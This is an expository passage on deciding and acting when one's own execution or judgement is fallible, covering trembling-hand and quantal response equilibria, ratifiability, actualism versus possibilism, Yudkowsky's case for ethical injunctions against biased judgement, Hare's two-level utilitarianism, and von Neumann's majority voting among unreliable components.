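| X | 100 | −400 | 75 |
| Y | 85 | 60 | 83.75 |

Drug X is better if the dose is measured correctly, but the clinician should choose Y unless she mismeasures doses less than about 3.2% of the time. If her error rate is higher than that, Y is the right choice even if she then mismeasures it. Choosing X would be a mistake even if she got lucky and the patient did very well.

A person may also be unable to attempt an act at all, as with the burnt block that nobody could try to paint. Pollock looks for a formula that covers both this and failed attempts. He starts from the value of trying, which already includes the results of failure. Multiplying the value of the completed act by the chance of success would leave out the harm that trying can do, as when someone hurts her back failing to move a boulder with a pry bar.

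Discounting that value by the chance of being able to try does not work either. Suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. Act A would bring another $10, but there is only an even chance that you will be able to try it. Act B would certainly bring another $1. Half of $20 is less than $11, so this rule favours B, although A is clearly the better bet. The discount should apply only to what the act adds:

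P(can try A) × [EV(trying A) − EV(doing nothing, given that one can try A)]

This gives A a value of $5 and B a value of $1. Pollock shows that the formula ranks acts in the same order as the expected values of policies of the form "try A if you can, and otherwise do nothing". But people often have a fallback. If you would find out in time that A was impossible, you could plan to do B instead, and that plan would be worth $5.50.

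### Trembling hands

When people's choices affect one another, each person also has to allow for the others' slips. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, the economist Reinhard Selten (1975) wanted to exclude equilibria that depend on unreasonable behaviour in parts of a game that the players never reach. His earlier definition of a "perfect" equilibrium was meant to do this but left some difficulties, so he proposed a new definition that used small mistakes.

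Suppose two neighbours with a common store of food can each share or grab. The table gives her payoff first.

| | He shares | He grabs |
|---|---|---|
| She shares | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |
| She grabs | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither ever slips, there are two equilibria in which each neighbour settles on one act. Both can grab, or both can share, since someone who grabs from a sharer gets 2, no more than she would have got by sharing. Now let ε be a small chance that he grabs by mistake when he meant to share. Her expected payoffs are then

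sharing: 2(1 − ε) = 2 − 2ε
grabbing: 2(1 − ε) + ε = 2 − ε

Grabbing is better for both of them however small ε is, so sharing is no longer an equilibrium. Both grabbing is still an equilibrium, because someone who expects the other to nearly always grab does better by grabbing.

In Selten's general definition, every player must play every strategy with at least some tiny probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in such games as those probabilities shrink to zero. The definition tests whether an equilibrium can withstand tiny mistakes, not how often people make them or whether they would bother to guard against them. If each neighbour slips 1% of the time, each loses about 0.02 to slips while they go on sharing, but they would lose about 1 each by switching to grabbing to guard against those slips.

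In a game with several moves, a player may expect to make mistakes later, and under Selten's definition she allows for them. Eric van Damme proposed a variant, quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which she allows for other people's future mistakes but assumes that she will make none, even if she has already made some. Jean-François Mertens preferred the variant, because fear of her own mistakes can lead a player to adopt a strategy that, if carried out perfectly, is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. This is a good objection to Selten's definition if the mistakes are only a mathematical device. But for someone who really makes them, avoiding a plan she is likely to bungle can be sensible, as it was for the nurse.

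### When costlier mistakes are rarer

Selten's definition allows a disastrous slip to be as likely as a harmless one. The economist Roger Myerson tightened it by requiring costlier mistakes to be much rarer than cheaper ones. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, made a similar idea into a statistical model of how people play, in which mistakes can be frequent. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often but not always, and each player's beliefs about how often the others choose each option are correct. In the most common version, the logit, the probability of choosing option a is

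P(a) = exp(λ × u(a)) / Σ exp(λ × u(b))

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a, given how the others play, and the sum runs over all the player's options b. If λ is 0, people choose at random. As λ grows, they make fewer mistakes and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Each neighbour's expected payoff is higher from grabbing than from sharing, by an amount equal to the probability that the other grabs. With λ = 1, each grabs about 66% of the time, and with λ = 5, about 99%. The two never come close to sharing reliably, because a neighbour who grabs by mistake loses nothing, even if the other always shares.

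McKelvey and Palfrey tested the model on existing experiments, including one by the economist Jack Ochs. Two players each chose between two options. If both chose the first, player 1 won 4 points, and if both chose the second, she won 1 point. If they chose differently, player 2 won 1 point. In the only Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses each option half the time, so player 2 cannot gain by favoring either option. Player 2 chooses the first option 20% of the time, which makes player 1's options equally good (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). One might expect the prize of 4 to make player 1 choose the first option more often, but it does not affect her equilibrium play.

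*Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) repeated the analysis and reproduced the original estimates. The table shows how often each player chose the first option.

| Rounds | Player 1, observed | Player 1, fitted | Player 2, observed | Player 2, fitted | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 3.31 |
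| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | effectively infinite |

In the first row, with points converted into 1982 cents, player 1's options are worth 0.427 and 0.172. The formula then gives

exp(1.85 × 0.427) / [exp(1.85 × 0.427) + exp(1.85 × 0.172)] ≈ 0.616

The model fits player 2's choices much better than Nash equilibrium does in the first 48 rounds, and its fit in rounds 33 to 48 is almost exact. But for player 1 in the first 16 rounds, the Nash prediction of 50% is closer to the data. Each block also has its own λ, which makes a good fit easier.

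No value of λ can account for the last four rounds. Player 2 chose the first option 28.5% of the time, which made player 1's first option the better one for her, yet she chose it less than half the time. Turocy's main method gives an estimate of λ near infinity, and a quicker method he also tried gives 0. With so few rounds, player 1 may have chosen the worse option more often by chance.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further assumptions about the errors, the model can fit any behaviour in any game of this kind, so a good fit is no evidence for it. The chapter *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* answers that "regular" versions, in which people must choose better options more often, strongly restrict what behaviour the model can fit, even without the logit formula. The last four rounds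 are the kind of result that a regular version excludes.

The model also does not distinguish slips of the hand from noisy valuation of the options. Noisy valuation makes serious mistakes rare because a large difference in value is hard to miss. Misreading the scale on a syringe is just as likely when the drug is dangerous, unless the nurse takes more care with it. If extra care reduced her slip rate with drug X from 5% to 2%, choosing X would be worth 90 and would again be her best option, so she needs to know her slip rate for each drug, not just her overall rate.

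### Deciding on an act and performing it

Richard Jeffrey used the possibility of slips to repair a flaw in his own version of decision theory. In that version, the value of an act depends on the probability of each outcome given the act, which causes trouble when an act is evidence of something it cannot influence. Suppose a woman and her twin, who thinks as she does, must each cooperate or defect without communicating. She gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If the twins act alike 95% of the time, then

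EU(cooperate) = 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85
EU(defect) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15

But her act has no effect on her twin, and defecting gets her 1 more whatever the twin does. Jeffrey came to think that his formula gave the wrong answer in such cases.

In 1983, Richard Jeffrey proposed that people should make only ratifiable decisions. *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) quotes his advice to choose what would be best for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen". Suppose a player in a prisoner's dilemma has a twin who is 95% likely to do what she decides, even if she then acts differently. If she has decided to cooperate, cooperating is worth 2.85, but defecting is worth 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1, or 3.85, so she cannot ratify her decision. If she has decided to defect, defecting is worth 1.15 and cooperating only 0.15, so she can ratify that decision.

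This comparison requires the probability that her twin cooperates, given that she decided to cooperate but then defected. If she were certain to do whatever she decided, that combination would have probability 0, and the conditional probability would be undefined. A small chance of a slip gives the combination a positive probability, so the conditional probability is defined.

Bas van Fraassen objected to Jeffrey's remedy with a version of the case in which the twins' slips match as well as their decisions. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* treats it as a case where fallibility in carrying out choices affects which theory is right. If she decides to cooperate but slips and defects, her twin has probably slipped too, so defecting is worth only 1.15 and she can ratify her decision to cooperate. By the same calculation, she can no longer ratify a decision to defect, even though defecting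 still gets her 1 more whatever her twin does. The remedy therefore works only if her slips are not evidence about her twin's behaviour, which her fallibility does not guarantee.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a definition that does without slips. Let K range over the states that she cannot influence, such as what her twin does, and let V be the value of an act in a given state. Then A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

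Σ P(K | A) × V(A and K) ≥ Σ P(K | A) × V(B and K)

She can apply this only if she knows which states she can't influence. But as Skyrms points out, she can then find the best act more simply, by weighting the states by their probabilities without conditioning on any act.

Some problems have no ratifiable act. In one of Skyrms's examples, a demon predicts which of two acts a person will choose and arranges for her to lose 50 or 100 if she does that act and nothing if she does the other. Whichever act she decides on, she will wish she were doing the other. Halpern reports that philosophers still disagree about whether people should always choose ratifiable acts.

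### Professor Procrastinate

People also fail to carry out their choices because they later choose differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) discusses a 1978 example from the philosopher Holly Smith. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that he will soon present at a job interview. If she agrees and writes the review, he will get a first-rate job. If she declines, he will ask someone else and get a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write it, he will get no job. She is able to write it, but if she agreed, she would freely put it off until it was too late.

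Actualists say that she should decline, because she should choose in light of what she would actually do. Possibilists say that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. As Cohen and Timmerman explain in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, actualists, unlike possibilists, hold that the mere truth of a claim about what someone would freely do can affect her obligations.

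The best argument for actualism is that a person who follows possibilist advice may bring about the worst outcome, and can know this in advance. If the student's life depended on getting a job, agreeing to review his paper would look indefensible. Possibilists reply that the reviewer has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the review, and a further obligation to decline if she is not going to write it. They can also accept that a friend should advise her to decline. Fred Feldman compares this to telling a contrary child to turn left when lives depend on his turning right, where the advice does good even though it is false.

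The best argument for possibilism is that only Procrastinate's own unwillingness stops her from writing the review. If actualists are right, a conscientious colleague would have to take it on, while Procrastinate is excused because she would neglect it. Pollock has a similar intuition about smaller matters. He often decides to go to the grocery store and never does, but he doesn't think this affects whether he should go. Simple versions of actualism also have a logical problem, because they give Procrastinate two obligations that she cannot both meet. She ought to agree and write the review, since doing both would be better than declining, but she also ought to decline, since declining is better than what would happen if she agreed.

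The argument about excuses has little force against slips. Nobody would accuse the nurse of evading a duty to use drug X, because she cannot stop her hand from slipping by deciding that it won't. Procrastinate can write the review when the time comes, but in one sense she cannot do it now. Smith distinguished being able to take each step when its turn comes from being able to ensure the whole sequence by wanting it at the start. Most actualists count as a person's options only what she can ensure in this second way, which removes the conflicting obligations.

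Travis Timmerman defends a hybrid view with a separate "practical" ought, under which a person sometimes should do a wrong act now to keep herself from doing a worse one later. This seems the best advice for Procrastinate. She should decline, though she can still be criticized for being someone who has to.

In practice she will not be certain what she would do, and some philosophers doubt that there is any fact about it before she chooses. *Probabilism* offers a solution for people who think that freedom requires such an open future. A simple way to use probabilities is to treat her later self as the nurse treated her hand. Suppose that agreeing and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and agreeing but not writing it is worth 0. If r is the probability that she would write the review after agreeing, then agreeing is worth 10r, and she should agree only if r is above one half.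 If she has written three of the last ten reviews she promised, she should decline. If setting aside Saturday now would raise r to 0.8, she should agree and set aside Saturday.

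## Fixed rules for a reasoner whose judgement may be biased

Professor Procrastinate could predict that she would neglect a review she still thought she ought to write. A person may also predict that she will be wrong about what she ought to do. If her judgement favours acts that benefit her, she may do harm while believing it is for the best. One proposed remedy is to follow certain fixed rules even when breaking them seems right.

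### The argument from corrupted hardware

Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) starts from an evolutionary conjecture about why revolutionaries often begin by believing themselves morally superior to the corrupt people in power and end up just as corrupt. Alignment Forum's *Ethical Injunction*, a summary of his essays on the subject, gives his reasoning. Our ancestors could gain by abusing power, but people who seemed likely to abuse it had trouble getting it. The surest way to seem honest is to believe in one's own honesty, so evolution may have favoured people who sincerely meant to do good but, once in power, enjoyed the usual abuses of it.

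Someone whose brain is biased towards seizing power would tend to feel that seizing it was right whether or not it was, so the feeling is weak evidence that it is right. Yudkowsky calls this "running on corrupted hardware". Because the bias does not feel like a bias, people told not to seize power when it merely *seems* beneficial will answer that in their case it really would be. He therefore words the rule more bluntly: for the good of the tribe, do not cheat to seize power even when that would benefit the tribe.

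He still defends the rule by its consequences, since people who think the end justifies the means tend to do terrible things. He calls this view "reflective consequentialism". Which rule people need depends on the direction of their bias. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that overestimate the harm they do to others by helping themselves. Without a rule to help themselves anyway, they would stop breathing for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

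*Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* would not impose its rule for humans on artificial minds that make well-calibrated estimates, because it argues that power corrupts people through a specific biological adaptation. Commenters reply that AIs competing with one another might face similar pressures.

One of these readers also asks Yudkowsky to define corruption and to consider whether powerful people are more corrupt than others. This is a fair criticism of the evolutionary story, but the argument requires only that people too often approve of harmful acts that benefit them, whatever the cause.

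### How often an approved breach is justified

Suppose that a charity's treasurer often has the chance to divert donors' money secretly to a project that she runs and thinks more useful. Suppose also that this is justified in 1 case in 1,000, and that her judgement approves 99% of justified breaches and 1% of unjustified ones. In 100,000 cases, 100 breaches would be justified and she approves 99 of them. The other 99,900 would be unjustified and she approves 999 of those. The probability that an approved breach is justified is therefore

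99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09

Her judgement is right 99% of the time, yet about ten out of eleven breaches she approves are wrong. False positives outnumber true positives, as they do with John's blood test.

Let π be the share of breaches that are justified, r the share of justified breaches that she approves and w the share of unjustified ones that she approves. A justified breach gains G and an unjustified one loses L, compared with keeping the rule. If she acts on her judgement, the average result per case is

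π × r × G − (1 − π) × w × L

If she always keeps the rule, the result is 0. Acting on her judgement is therefore better only if

G / L > (w / r) × (1 − π) / π

With the figures above, the gain must be about ten times the loss. The economist Ronald Heiner used a "reliability condition" of this kind in his 1983 article *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* to explain why people follow rules instead of working out the best act each time.

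The result depends heavily on the figures. In each row below, the treasurer approves 99% of justified breaches.

| Share of breaches that are justified | Unjustified breaches she approves | Chance that an approved breach is justified | Gain needed, as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0.2% | 505 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 91% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 92% | 0.09 |
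| 1 in 10 | 50% | 18% | 4.5 |

The second row is closest to Yudkowsky's argument. In the first row, the treasurer's approval is strong evidence, since it raises the probability that the breach is justified from 0.1% to 9%. The rule does better there only because justified breaches are so rare. If bias leads her to approve half of all unjustified breaches, her approval only doubles the probability, to 0.2%.

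Case-by-case judgement works better than a fixed rule when exceptions are common and the reasoner's errors are rare. For example, people often have good reasons to break a lunch appointment and lose little if they misjudge a case, so a fixed rule against it would be silly. Fixed rules against theft and murder make much more sense, because justified exceptions are rare and a mistake does great harm.

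Yudkowsky applies his argument to a thought experiment in which pushing one innocent person in front of a train is the only way to save five others. The philosopher stipulates that the push will certainly work. Yudkowsky imagines replying that no human could know that. If the chance of saving the five were only 9%, a push would save 0.45 lives on average and kill one person. But he admits that this reply is a dodge, because people can be forced to make such choices. He points out that every legal system implies some answer to how many innocent people may be imprisoned in order to imprison the guilty. The 9% figure would also no longer apply if people really could be certain that the push would work.

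The hardest figure to estimate is w. In a comment on *Ethical Injunctions*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, a reader named Crowe observes that everyone who has carried out an evil plan for the greater good first made a calculation that favoured it. This shows that such calculations can go wrong, but not how often, because it leaves out everyone whose calculation led them to stop.

Single scandals have the same limitation. Several posts on the Effective Altruism Forum linked to Yudkowsky's essay in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give his fortune to good causes, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. His case illustrates the danger, but the treasurer cannot use it to estimate how often her own approval would be mistaken.

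### Whether the problem lies outside decision theory

Yudkowsky describes untrusted hardware as "wholly outside the realm of classical decision theory". He thinks it belongs to a theory of agents who reason about their own reasoning, though he does not say how such a theory would treat it. He seems to overstate the point, since the treasurer's calculation uses only Bayes' theorem and expected utility. She treats her approval as a reading from an instrument with a known error rate, much as Anton treated his choice of dose after he heard about the mushrooms.

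But the ideal agent of the standard theory would not need this calculation, because she has already taken account of any reason to distrust her conclusions. The treasurer has a separate impression that the breach is right and has to decide how much to trust it. To do so, she must follow Independence and set aside the detailed reasons that persuaded her, as Aisha had to set aside her fuel calculation.

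She must also estimate the gain and the loss with the same biased judgement. Suppose the true gain is three times the true loss, but she estimates the gain at twice its true size and the loss at half. Her estimated ratio will be 12, which is above the threshold of 10, so she will take the money. If she knew the size of her bias, she could correct for it by requiring a ratio of 40. But if she underestimates her bias, she will set the threshold too low, and she is most likely to underestimate it when she wants the money.

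The problem is much easier for the standard theory if she considers it before she is tempted. She can then use the formula above to compare a policy of keeping the rule with a policy of judging each case, and choose the better one. As in bounded optimality, she treats her later judgement as part of the system whose performance she is predicting. The theory can therefore justify a fixed rule for someone who is unbiased when she adopts it, but it is less useful to someone whose bias is already affecting her judgement.

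### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

Many consequentialists distinguish a *standard of rightness*, which specifies what makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing acts. This lets them advise, without contradiction, against doing something even when it is right. They can hold that the right act is always the one with the best consequences, yet advise people not to choose by estimating consequences. In 100 of the treasurer's 100,000 cases, diverting the money would be right by this standard. If she keeps the rule in those cases, she acts wrongly, but she may still be following the best procedure available to her.

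The philosopher R. M. Hare worked out a theory of this kind in his 1981 book *Moral Thinking*. At the *intuitive* level, people follow simple general principles, such as not stealing. At the *critical* level, they set their moral intuitions aside and choose which principles to follow at the intuitive level. Thomas Nagel explains in the *London Review of Books* that Hare derives the rules of critical thinking from the logic of moral concepts alone, and believes that they lead to utilitarianism.

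Hare illustrates the two levels with an "archangel" and a "prole". The archangel has unlimited knowledge and no human weaknesses and can think critically all the time, while the prole can think only intuitively. Real people fall somewhere between them. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that philosophers such as Hare had already discussed Yudkowsky's reply to the train problem, with angels in place of AIs.

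The two writers differ over when people may set the rules aside. According to *Two-level utilitarianism*, Hare calls for critical thinking when principles conflict, or when a case is so highly unusual in some way that it's doubtful whether the principles fit. Both conditions leave room for bias. For example, a treasurer who wants the money can easily persuade herself that her own case is unusual.

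Her principles will also conflict almost every time she is tempted, because her duty to respect the donors' wishes conflicts with her duty to help people in need. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that intuitive rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes, and that people often have no ready-made rule at all. If so, they must use critical thinking very often, and the intuitive level gives them little protection from their biases. Yudkowsky's rules are less exposed to this problem because most of them are prohibitions. People can usually obey several prohibitions at once, if only by doing nothing, whereas two duties to help may require them to be in different places.

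Bernard Williams objected that people cannot combine the outlook of someone who simply has these moral dispositions with that of an archangel, who sees the dispositions as a means to good results. *Moral Thinking and Common Morality* answers with a psychological theory that people have both an immediate, instinctive way of thinking and a more deliberate one. The theory makes it plausible that one person can think in both ways, but it does not show that she will still feel bound by her principles once she regards them as useful devices.

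A related objection is that Hare's theory weakens people's commitment to their principles, whereas a religious believer may obey the same principles believing them to be the will of God. This is a serious practical problem for anyone who adopts a rule to guard against her own bias. If the treasurer thinks of the rule as a device that works in most cases, she has a reason to look for the cases where it fails.

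### The temptation to recalculate

In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky defines an ethical injunction as a rule not to do something even when it is the right thing to do. Toby Ord commented that this wording was confused and suggested saying that people should never do certain things even if they are exceedingly confident that those things are right. Ord's version gives a rule for making decisions without implying that it can be wrong to do the right thing.

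Besides corrupted hardware, Yudkowsky's second reason for injunctions is that some kinds of act are "black-swan bets", which occasionally end in disaster for reasons the person did not foresee. Suppose that breaking a rule gains 1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 100 in the tenth. Breaking it then loses 9.1 on average. But someone who breaks the rule five times has a 59% chance of seeing only gains (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59), and she may conclude that the rule was too cautious. This reason applies even to people with no selfish bias.

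Yudkowsky's main example is self-deception. Someone may take comfort in a false belief for years and then, when she finds a lump, pray instead of going to a doctor. A person who has deceived herself cannot estimate the risk, because she no longer knows the facts it depends on.

Several commenters offered exceptions, such as a victim of childhood abuse who might be better off not knowing, or someone in a persecuting society who might let the truth slip. Yudkowsky accepts that people have sometimes been better off with a false belief. He compares this to a lottery, in which some ticket always wins but nobody knows beforehand which one to buy.

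Yudkowsky defends injunctions even for people who know about bias and black-swan bets and can include them in the calculation. An obvious objection is that such a person should rob a bank if it still looks worthwhile after all the corrections. He questions whether the reasoning behind those corrections can be trusted, asking, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?"

Suppose the treasurer reviews each breach she has approved, and the review is as reliable as her first judgement. If the errors in the two judgements are independent, a breach that passes both has a 91% chance of being justified. But suppose her wish for the money also influences the review, so that she passes 90% of the unjustified breaches she had already approved. She will feel that she has been twice as careful, but the chance that a breach is justified rises only from 9% to about 10%.

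Yudkowsky also reports that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always argue for more lenient rules. If they were only correcting mistakes, some of them should conclude that the old rules were too lax, especially in a more complicated world. He says he has had to make his own ethics stricter than what he was taught. His evidence is personal experience rather than a count, but it is still useful to check whether a revision loosens the rules. The treasurer should be more suspicious of a revision that lets her take the money than of one that requires her to publish her accounts.

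In another essay, he asks whether ethical rules are prices or bindings. Under the formula, the treasurer's rule is a price, since she may break it for a gain of more than ten times the loss. A binding holds however large the gain. According to the Alignment Forum page, bindings can be valuable because some opportunities exist only for people who would not exploit them. For example, a murderer will confess to a priest only if he expects the priest to keep silent, so priests who made an exception for murderers would hear no such confessions to report.

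In the same way, donors who knew that the treasurer would divert their money for a large enough benefit might give her less. This argument for binding her to a fixed rule would apply even if her judgement were perfect, but only when other people can predict what she will do.

### When the same judgement chooses the rule

People who cannot trust their judgement about a single case may not be able to trust it about a general rule either. The economist Robin Hanson raised a version of this problem in a comment on *Ethical Injunctions*. Social training can teach people to treat almost any rule as beyond their competence to question, including "Never question our noble leader". Yudkowsky's warning against cleverness would then discourage them from questioning the leader.

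One reply is to choose rules before temptation arises. Yudkowsky says people should not wait until they are really tempted before working out whether they are smarter than their ethics. The treasurer is more likely to choose a sound rule about donations before she has a project that needs the money. Choosing early helps with bias from a particular temptation, but not with a lasting prejudice. Someone who has always thought her own group superior will adopt biased rules whenever she chooses them.

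People can also rely on rules that others have tested. Yudkowsky mentions the Enlightenment thinkers who debated the lessons of history, and one commenter proposes studying people who greatly influenced history to see which rules led to good results. Such a study would give the treasurer evidence that does not depend on her own sense of what is right. It would also answer Hanson if societies that forbade criticism of their leaders turned out to have done badly. But historical records are biased too, because whether a breach is remembered as wise leadership or as a crime may depend on whether it succeeded.

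These replies support some rules much better than others. The treasurer has good reason to trust a rule that people with opposed interests accept, that she adopted before she could gain by breaking it, and that has a long record. A rule that mainly benefits the people who teach it deserves less trust. Yudkowsky's question about meta-reasoning applies to the defence of such a rule as much as to the case for breaking it.

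### New cases and very high stakes

Fixed rules reflect past experience, so they can fail when circumstances change. A rule against opening other people's letters does not settle what an employer may do with email. Yudkowsky concedes that the lessons of the past have limited power, which is why he does not simply recommend the ethics people grew up with. For a new kind of case, the treasurer may have no good estimate of how often a breach is justified. If a breach is justified 1 time in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000, the table shows that a fixed rule could be a serious mistake.

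With the original figures, the treasurer should break the rule for a gain of 100 times the loss. But claims of enormous benefits may be correct less often. If only 1 in 100,000 breaches with such a claimed benefit were justified, the gain would have to be about 1,010 times the loss, so 100 times would not be enough. Higher stakes therefore strengthen the case for breaking a rule only if the claimed benefits grow faster than the reliability of such claims declines.

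Yudkowsky himself doubts that any injunction should bind people in every situation. His example is from the Second World War, when Norwegian saboteurs boarded the ferry *Hydro* to sink a shipment of heavy water that Germany needed for its nuclear research. A watchman discovered them but agreed to ignore them after they said they were escaping the Gestapo. Their leader, Knut Haukelid, considered warning him but decided against it because it might endanger the mission. The ferry sank, killing 18 people. Yudkowsky says he cannot condemn the decision, although he thinks Germany very likely would not have built a bomb anyway.

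The saboteurs had little to gain personally, so the argument from corrupted hardware counts less against them than against the treasurer. A commenter makes the same point about planting a bomb in Hitler's car in 1942, since the bomber would have risked death by torture. Another replies that the first is assuming Hitler's death would have stopped the war or the killing of the Jews. Willingness to suffer for a plan is some evidence that selfishness has not distorted the decision, but it does not make the plan more likely to work.

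## Repetition, checking and comparison with other reasoners

The treasurer's review of her own decisions was of little use unless its errors were independent of those in her first judgement. The same is true of checking arithmetic. A reasoner can reduce slips by redoing a calculation or asking someone else to do it, but she then has to combine the answers, and she can make a mistake in combining them.

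### Majority votes among unreliable parts

John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. Without error control, the output of a long process becomes nearly random. Suppose a memory circuit stores a yes or a no and has a 1% chance of flipping it in each cycle. After 100 cycles, the stored answer is right with probability ½ + ½ × 0.98^100, or about 0.57, little better than a coin toss.

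His basic remedy is to run three copies of the machine and accept the answer that most of them give. If each copy errs with probability e, independently of the others, exactly two are wrong with probability 3e²(1 − e) and all three with probability e³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

3e² − 2e³

which turns an error rate of 10% into 2.8%.

The part that takes the vote can fail as well. If it reverses the result with probability r, the final answer is wrong when the majority is wrong and the vote works, or when the majority is right and the vote fails. The total is

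r + (1 − 2r)(3e² − 2e³)

With r at 1%, the 2.8% rises to 3.7%. The result can't be more reliable than the vote, however good the copies are. A woman who adds a column three times but writes down the winning total wrongly 1% of the time will be wrong at least 1% of the time.

A long computation needs many votes, and each vote works on the results of earlier ones. To find out where the error rate ends up, von Neumann looked for rates that a vote leaves unchanged:

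e = r + (1 − 2r)(3e² − 2e³)

One solution is always e = ½, because a vote among coin tosses is another coin toss. Dividing by (e − ½) leaves a quadratic equation,

(1 − 2r)e² − (1 − 2r)e + r = 0

whose solutions are

e = ½ × [1 ± √((1 − 6r) / (1 − 2r))]

If r is above 1/6, the number under the root is negative, so ½ is the only error rate that further votes leave unchanged. With r at 20%, for example, an error rate of 10% rises to 22% after one vote, 27% after two and 31% after three, and continues towards 50%. If r is below 1/6, any error rate that starts below ½ settles at the lower solution, which is roughly r + 3r² when r is small. It is about 11% when r is 8% and 1.03% when r is 1%.

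Voting can therefore help in the long run only if r is below 1/6, but a working machine needs more reliable parts than that. In von Neumann's full construction, the same unreliable parts do both the computing and the voting. A computing step combines inputs that are supposed to differ, so it can't outvote their errors, and the errors add up. He found that each part must fail less than 0.73% of the time. The number of parts also triples with every further step, so a process 20 steps deep needs about 3.5 billion parts. A process of 160 steps would need around 2 × 10^76, which von Neumann said was slightly more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

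He therefore proposed a second design, multiplexing, in which a bundle of lines carries each message. If more than 93% of the lines are active, the message is yes, and if fewer than 7% are active, it is no. Between computing steps, the machine shuffles the lines and takes majority votes among groups of three, which pushes the bundle back towards one extreme. No single part determines the output, so the machine can be more reliable than any of its parts. He estimated that a bundle would need about 20,000 lines, too many for the technology of 1952 but perhaps not for a brain. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of the theory of neural networks, recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

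### Voting on steps or on totals

A person doing a long calculation can take a majority vote on the final answer or on each step. The woman in the earlier example has a sum with 20 steps and a 1% chance of a slip in each. She can add the whole column three times and take the majority total, or she can do each step three times and carry the majority result forward. Both plans need 60 additions.

| Plan | Chance of a wrong total if votes never fail | If each vote fails 1% of the time |
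|---|---|---|
| Add once | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Add three times and vote on the total | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| Vote after each step | 0.6% | 18.7% |

Voting on each step is far better than voting once if the votes are reliable, because it stops a slip before it can spoil the rest of the sum. But it requires 20 votes. If she is as likely to slip in comparing three results as in adding two figures, the extra work leaves her slightly worse off than adding the column once. Frequent checks are worthwhile when checking is much more reliable than the work being checked.

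### Errors with a common cause

These calculations assume that one attempt's errors are independent of another's. If something makes every attempt go wrong together, a vote will confirm the mistake. Let c be the probability of such a shared cause, and let m be the probability that the majority is wrong when the cause is absent. The overall error rate is

c + (1 − c) × m

More attempts can reduce m almost to zero, but the total never falls below c. In the next table, each attempt is wrong 10% of the time. In the last column, a shared cause accounts for 2 of those 10 percentage points.

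| Attempts | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, with a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

Shared causes of error also weaken the evidence that agreement provides. Suppose the woman adds her column twice and gets the same total. If her slips are independent and two wrong totals match only 5% of the time, her credence in the total should rise from 0.82 to about 0.998. If there is also a 2% chance that the page has a smudged figure that she misreads the same way every time, her credence should be about 0.978, and further additions cannot raise it above 0.98.

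To get past this limit, she has to change the procedure instead of repeating it. Adding from the bottom up helps if she tends to lose her place at a certain line. It doesn't help with the smudge, for which she needs another copy of the figures.

Von Neumann admitted that independence was an unrealistic assumption, since a part's failure rate may depend on its inputs, age and surroundings. Feedback can also make errors persist. In one of his examples, a circuit that should fire on every other beat misses one, then keeps firing at the wrong times until it happens to make another mistake. A bundle of such circuits would be no better than one if each received only its own output, so his design shuffles the lines.

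### Answering the same question twice

When the answer is a quantity, such as a distance or a percentage, people can average their attempts instead of voting. Suppose each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of ρ. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

Averaging two equally accurate estimates with independent errors halves the variance. If the same person makes both estimates and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the variance by only 10%, and averaging more of her estimates can reduce it by no more than 20%. If her errors have a correlation of 0.2 with those of an equally accurate colleague, averaging one estimate from each reduces the variance by 40%, which is more than she could achieve with any number of her own estimates.

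The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested the effect in 2008 by having people guess the answers to factual questions twice. On average, the mean of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, so the second guess added some information. The gain was greater when people made the second guess three weeks later instead of immediately. One explanation is that people partly forget their first guess and recall different facts, which makes the errors in the two guesses less correlated. Averaging in another person's guess still helped more than averaging in one's own second guess.

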